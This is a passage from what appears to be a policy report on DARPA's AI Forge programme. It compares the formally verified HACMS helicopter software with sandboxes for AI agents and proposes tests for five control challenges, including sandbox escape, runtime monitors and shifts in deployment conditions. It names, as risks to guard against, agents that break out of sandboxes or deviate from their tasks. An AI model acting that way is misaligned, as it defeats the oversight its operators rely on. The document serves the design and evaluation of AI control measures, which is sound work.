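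The assurance still had limits. DARPA assumed that the hardware was correct and ruled out attacks by people who could touch the vehicle. Fisher and colleagues describe a case where such an assumption failed. Independent researchers found 325 bugs in C compilers, which translate code into machine instructions. Some were in CompCert, whose developers had proved it correct, but these were in a part that the proof left out and in the description of the hardware. About six years of computing time spent testing the part that the proof covered turned up no incorrect translations.

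### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

HACMS is a good precedent for sandboxes. The testers with full control of one compartment were in much the same position as an untrustworthy agent, and the proof would apply to a stronger agent too, as long as the proof's assumptions held.

But the HACMS helicopter didn't need the software in that compartment to fly, so it stayed in the air when the testers destroyed the camera program. The intelligence office needs its agent to sort reports. If the agent ruins its own compartment while the databases stay safe, the office has avoided a disaster, but the reports are still unsorted.

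The researchers could also state what they wanted to prove, since "Discard any command without valid credentials" is a precise rule, unlike "Tell the analyst what she would want to know about the port." Writing such a rule in mathematical form can still take skill. Fisher and colleagues found that even a kernel's correct behaviour was hard to write down, and they suggest this is one reason proving seL4 correct took so much more work than proving CompCert correct.

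People also used to doubt the comparison because proving software correct took so much work. Designing and writing seL4 took about two person-years, proving it correct took another 11, and work on tools and methods took nine more. The proof was 48 times as long as the code. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) wrote that such proofs were rare in industry because of the labour and expertise they required, and that he expected AI to change that.

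AI has already made formal verification much faster. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimated that people would need 132,800 hours to put a 166-page mathematical paper by OpenAI into a form that a computer could check. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. Software engineers are seeing the same change. Slides from Lean (2026) quote a Microsoft researcher who works on the company's main cryptographic library as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." In October, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, described using AI agents to verify an operating-system kernel on a detailed model of the hardware, including interrupts and power failures.

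Making proofs easier to produce could make provably secure sandboxes practical for many more agencies. Proofs don't help with requirements that nobody can state precisely, so the main difficulty would become writing an adequate specification rather than proving that a system meets it.

### Is adoption the real bottleneck?

HACMS also shows how slowly good methods can spread. The seL4 proof dates from 2009, and the programme ended in April 2017, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*. Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale* recounts that Congress later directed the Pentagon to study the programme's methods. Yet in 2025 DARPA was still arranging pilot projects with the military services, starting with the MQ-9 Reaper drone. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* gives each project about 24 months to measure the time, money and expertise needed to adopt the tools.

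The participants in Singapore similarly found that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that researchers had predicted some of the most prominent ones and known for years how to reduce the risk. They blamed weak incentives and concluded that technical solutions would be far from sufficient without supporting policies.

Suppose poor safeguards would lead to 100 incidents a year, existing methods would stop 80% of them, and half of all companies use those methods. There would then be 60 incidents. The table compares two ways to reduce that number, first with today's models and then with stronger models, for which existing methods stop only 30% of incidents.

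| Policy | Incidents with today's models | Incidents with stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Half of companies use existing methods | 60 | 85 |
| All companies use existing methods | 20 | 70 |
| Half of companies use a new method that stops 90% | 55 | 55 |

With today's models, wider adoption prevents 40 incidents and the new method only five. With stronger models, the new method does better if it still works on them. We can't tell from a list of past incidents which case will apply in two years. The list probably also makes prevention look easier than it was, because investigators looking back know which precaution to look for.

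Research can make a safeguard cheaper or less disruptive, so that more companies use it, although the table treats research and adoption as alternatives. DARPA wants AI Forge to reduce the risk of these problems enough for frontier companies to invest in them. A sandbox that slows an agent by 2% instead of 30% might therefore matter more than one with a stronger proof.

Buyers can help too. Fisher and colleagues hoped military contracts would start to require proofs, so that suppliers would learn the skills and reuse them in products such as pacemakers. They also suggested companies would invest more in proofs if they had to pay for the damage their software caused. An agency could similarly require safeguards in its contracts for AI agents, but only safeguards that it can describe and test.

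### What a fundamental result would have to survive

An incremental result improves one system under known conditions, while a fundamental one should also hold for stronger models, under changed conditions, at the speed a mission requires and when checked independently. DARPA's guide supports each of these criteria in general terms. The stricter versions in the last column are a synthesis of the evidence in earlier sections, not official requirements.

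| Condition | What DARPA asks for | Stricter version (synthesis) |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger models | Groundwork for human control of more capable systems | The method works without redesign on a model released after the team finished it |
| Changed conditions | Predictable behaviour when the task, the operator's intent or the context shifts | The method works in conditions that outsiders choose and the team has not seen |
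| Mission speed | Fast intervention that does not disrupt the mission | The method meets a time limit set before the test |
| Independent checking | Evidence that stakeholders can verify | People with no stake in the outcome repeat the test and can publish the result |

HACMS would do well by these standards. Its proofs did not depend on the attacker's skill, and the compartments held in flight as well as on the ground. A separate team ran the attacks. In a standard test of passing messages between programs, seL4 was about 10% slower than a rival without such proofs, taking 227 processor cycles compared with 206. It would fail under some changed conditions, such as a faulty chip or an attacker with physical access.

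The next table applies the same approach to the five control challenges. Its fundamental results follow the goals in DARPA's guide. The incremental results, the tests and all the numbers are a synthesis.

| Challenge | Incremental result | Fundamental result | Test that would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for direction | Training makes a model better at declining questions on one benchmark | A model recognises its limits and asks for help when its goals or circumstances change | Move the agent from the border to the port without retraining. It must make no mistakes in 600 decisions taken alone, and ask about no more than one draft in ten |
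| Records of origin and change | Every component has a signature and a date | Officials can tell what changed and how it affects risk, even when AI systems made the parts | Outsiders secretly make five of ten updates riskier. The office must identify all five before using any of them |
| Sandboxing | Current agents fail to get out during tests | A proof shows that the limits hold whatever the agent does, and the agent remains useful | Substitute a stronger agent, have outsiders check the proof and its assumptions, and compare the work done with and without the sandbox |
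| Runtime correction | A monitor stops familiar kinds of misbehaviour | The system corrects unfamiliar deviations in time and returns the agent to its task | Outsiders introduce new faults during a full-speed exercise, then count the harmful actions, false alarms and abandoned tasks |
| Predictive tests | A harder benchmark separates the best models | Test results predict how often an agent will fail on a mission | The team publishes its predictions before 20 exercises, and others compare them with the results |

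Each test is designed to guard against an easy success. The first limits how often the agent can ask about drafts, because an agent that asked about every draft would make no mistakes alone. Somebody guessing which five of ten updates were riskier would identify all five only about once in 252 attempts. In the last test, the team would give a range for each of 20 failure rates and claim 90% confidence in each range, so about 18 should contain the true result. If 15 or fewer did, the team's confidence would be hard to believe, because a result that low would occur only about 4% of the time if the claim were accurate.

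The five-point gain from the best added safeguard on ControlBench would be incremental even if it were replicated. Cutting the failure rate to 1% would be far more impressive, but a method tuned to those 900 tasks might fail on others, and the researchers would still have to show that the agent completed legitimate work.

A method can be worth adopting without passing every part of its test. If a monitor works only on today's models, an office can use it until it changes models, as long as officials don't treat it as a lasting solution. The test's thresholds should also vary with the job. A ship's crew may need a correction within a second, while an analyst can wait a minute.

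The condition about stronger models is the hardest for AI Forge to check, because a Project Venture lasts only 12 months. A team could finish its method in the sixth month, leave it unchanged, and test it in the twelfth on whatever models had come out since. That would catch methods that fail almost immediately. To learn whether the others last for several generations of models, DARPA or another agency would have to pay for more tests after the project ends.
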